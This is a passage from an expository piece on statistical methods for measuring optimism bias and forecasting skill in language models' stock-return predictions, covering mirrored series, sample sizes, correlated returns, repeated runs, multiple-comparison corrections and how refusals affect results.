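In a test of tilt, the scoring rule shows the models that the tester wants a forecast, but the tester can avoid mentioning optimism and can use the same wording for every model. Using returns from after the models' training removes the route that Cao and colleagues suspect. In an additional run, the tester could tell the models that their optimism is being compared, which would show directly whether the tilt changes.

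### The mirror test

A model that forecasts a gain may be optimistic, or it may be extrapolating from a recent rise. Showing it the same series with every sign reversed separates the two. If $f(r)$ is the forecast after the series $r$ and $f(-r)$ is the forecast after its mirror image, then

$$\text{tilt} = \frac{f(r) + f(-r)}{2}, \qquad \text{trend response} = \frac{f(r) - f(-r)}{2}.$$

If a model forecasts +1.5% for the original series and −0.5% for the mirrored one, its tilt is the average of the two, +0.5%, and its trend response is half the difference, 1.0%. With the same trend response but no tilt, it would have forecast +1.0% and −1.0%. A model that was optimistic and ignored the past would have forecast the same positive number for both series.

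With probabilities, the mirror test combines well with inverted pairs, and the four answers also reveal a preference for high numbers. Suppose a model gives these answers about a series with no drift:

| | Chance of a rise | Chance of a fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original series | 65% | 41% |
| Mirrored series | 49% | 57% |

The average of all four answers is 53%, so the model overstates the chance of whatever the question asks about by 3 points. Its combined chance of a rise is the average of its stated chance of a rise and 100% minus its stated chance of a fall. This is 62% for the original and 46% for the mirror image. The average of these two figures is 54%, a tilt of 4 points toward a rise, and half their difference is a trend response of 8 points. The two rows should have the same total, as they do here. If they don't, the preference for high numbers depends on the series, and the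 three effects don't simply add up.

The tilt calculation assumes that the right answer is zero on average. That's true when the prompt describes a driftless series as an unnamed quantity, but not when it calls the numbers stock returns. A sensible forecaster who believes that stocks return 0.8% a month would forecast close to +0.8% for both versions, since five years of returns reveal very little about a stock's true average. By that benchmark, the model with an average forecast of +0.5% is slightly pessimistic.

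Mirroring a real stock's returns also produces a series that doesn't look much like a stock's. A company that gained 0.8% a month now loses 0.8% a month. The returns on the calls in Zhang's record had a long upper tail for all three language models, and reversing such returns produces occasional crashes without comparable surges. A knowledgeable model might reasonably treat this as a company in trouble. Some mirrored returns are impossible, because a share that gained 120% can't lose 120%. Reversing logarithmic returns fixes this by turning the 120% gain into a 55% loss, but the percentage returns are then no longer exact opposites, since a 10% gain becomes a 9% loss.

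A model that almost never forecasts a loss, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would also distort the result. If the model in the example never forecast below zero, it would answer +1.5% and 0%. Its tilt would rise to 0.75% and its trend response would fall to 0.75%, although its expectations for the two series hadn't changed. Probabilities are less vulnerable to this, and the simulated series avoid most of the other distortions, so the design mirrors only those.

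### How many questions it takes

Suppose Model A says "up" for 70% of 400 stocks and another model says it for 60%. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} = 0.034,$$

so the gap of 10 points is about three standard errors. A test with around 350 stocks per model would detect a true gap of this size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level.

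Skill is much harder to detect. To distinguish 52% accuracy from 50% with the same reliability, a tester needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

independent items. Ruling out that much skill takes just as many. With 4,900 items, the margin of error is 1.4 points, so a model that scores exactly 50% could have a true accuracy of up to 51.4%. With 400, the margin is 4.9 points. Tilt is cheap to detect, while the absence of skill is expensive to establish.

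Comparing the models' answers to each question makes the tilt cheaper still. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models face the same questions. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho_{AB}},$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' answers. If both models tend to like the same companies and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points, and the gap of 10 points becomes more than four standard errors. Miller's point was about models that find the same questions difficult, but the arithmetic is the same.

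### Stocks that share a date

These figures assume independent items, and stocks tend to rise and fall together. If a tester collects $n$ calls in groups of $m$ stocks per date, and correctness has a correlation of $\rho$ within a date, the calls carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 stocks on each of 20 dates and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 calls are worth about 60. The margin of error for accuracy grows from 4.9 to nearly 13 points.

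Adding more stocks per date barely helps, because each date is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent calls, or 3.3 in this example. Reaching 4,900 independent calls would take about 1,470 monthly dates, or more than 120 years. The period after a widely used model's training is far too short for this with monthly returns, and Gao and colleagues note in their work on look-ahead bias that its shortness limits statistical power.

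The correlation isn't the same for every model, however. Suppose half of all stocks rise in the long run, the directions of two stocks on the same date have a correlation of $\rho_s$, and a model says "up" at random with probability $q$. The correlation in correctness is then

$$\rho = (2q-1)^2\rho_s.$$

A model that always says "up" is right or wrong about the whole market together, so the correlation between its results on the same date is the full 0.3. For Model A, which says "up" 70% of the time, the correlation is only 0.05, and its 400 calls provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. Judging the skill of a more one-sided model therefore requires more dates.

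Overlapping periods also reduce the number of independent observations. Zhang scored 930 of Claude's calls from 160 dates, but each call covered roughly the next 20 trading days, and 160 dates contain only eight such periods that don't overlap. To allow for this, Zhang resampled whole blocks of 20 consecutive dates. For one trading policy in the study, the estimated gain beyond what market exposure explained was 4.9% per 20 days. The resampling gave a range that included zero, although another standard correction gave one that didn't.

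Tilt's margin of error is affected by correlated answers but not by correlated returns, because tilt doesn't depend on outcomes. If a model answers "up" more often for every stock in months when the market has been rising, and its answers have a correlation of 0.1 within a date, the 400 answers provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. The gap between 70% and 60% would then be less than two standard errors. Comparing the models question by question removes any effect that is the same for both, and Miller gives a version of the standard error that accounts for the remaining correlation within groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

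Asking whether each stock will finish the month in the top half of its group of 20 would avoid much of the problem, because the base rate is then exactly 50%, whatever the market does. If a model considers the stocks one at a time and gives an average probability of 58%, it is overrating them by 8 points. That shows a bias in favour of individual companies, but it doesn't show what the model expects from the market.

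### Repeats, multiple comparisons and refusals

Asking the same question several times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't create new questions. Miller splits the variance of an average over $n$ questions into two parts,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2/K}{n},$$

where $x$ is the model's expected answer to a question, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of its answers around that expectation, and $K$ is the number of repeats. If Model A has a 70% chance of saying "up" for every stock, repeats are as useful as new stocks. If it always says "up" for the same 70% of stocks, they add nothing.

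Real models fall somewhere in between. When Liu reran the commercial agents on the same data, two runs reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), simulated traders responded to the same announcement in four batches of 150 decisions each. Traders using Mistral made 36 to 41 purchases per batch and no sales, while those using Qwen made 65 to 68 sales and no purchases. These counts varied little between batches, but they all come from one announcement, and running more batches would not show how the models respond to a different one.

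Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to make a model give nearly the same answer every time, since this can change the result as well as reduce the noise. A model with a 55% chance of answering "up" for each stock at the normal temperature would answer "up" every time at zero.

Comparing many models makes false alarms likely. Five models form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false difference. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The gap between 70% and 60% has a p-value of 0.003. If it were the largest gap, it would pass among ten pairs, where the threshold is 0.005, but fail among the 120 pairs that 16 models form, where the threshold is about 0.0004. *evalci*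 (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair, including those a tester might prefer not to report.

Refusals need a rule set in advance, because how they are handled can tilt the results. Cho and Koshiyama treated answers of exactly 50% as refusals and left them out. These made up 2% to 30% of answers, depending on the model. But 50% may be an excellent answer for a stock. If a model says 50% for 80 stocks and 65% for 20, its average is 53%, but leaving out the 50% answers would raise it to 65%.

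Kong and colleagues want tests of financial AI to accept "no trade" as a valid answer, which makes sense for a system that will handle money. A measurement of tilt should require a probability in the main run and can offer the option to decline in a separate run. How often a model declines may depend on its assigned role. In the simulated market, Mistral traders told to preserve capital never acted on the announcement in 51 opportunities, while those told to be opportunistic acted in 26 of 41.

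Some models will refuse anyway, and the tester can then report the range of possible results. If Model A declines 10% of the questions and says "up" for 70% of the rest, its share would have been between 63% and 73% if it had answered every question, which is still above another model's 60%. If it declines 20% instead, the range is 56% to 76%, and the tester can no longer tell which model leans further towards gains.
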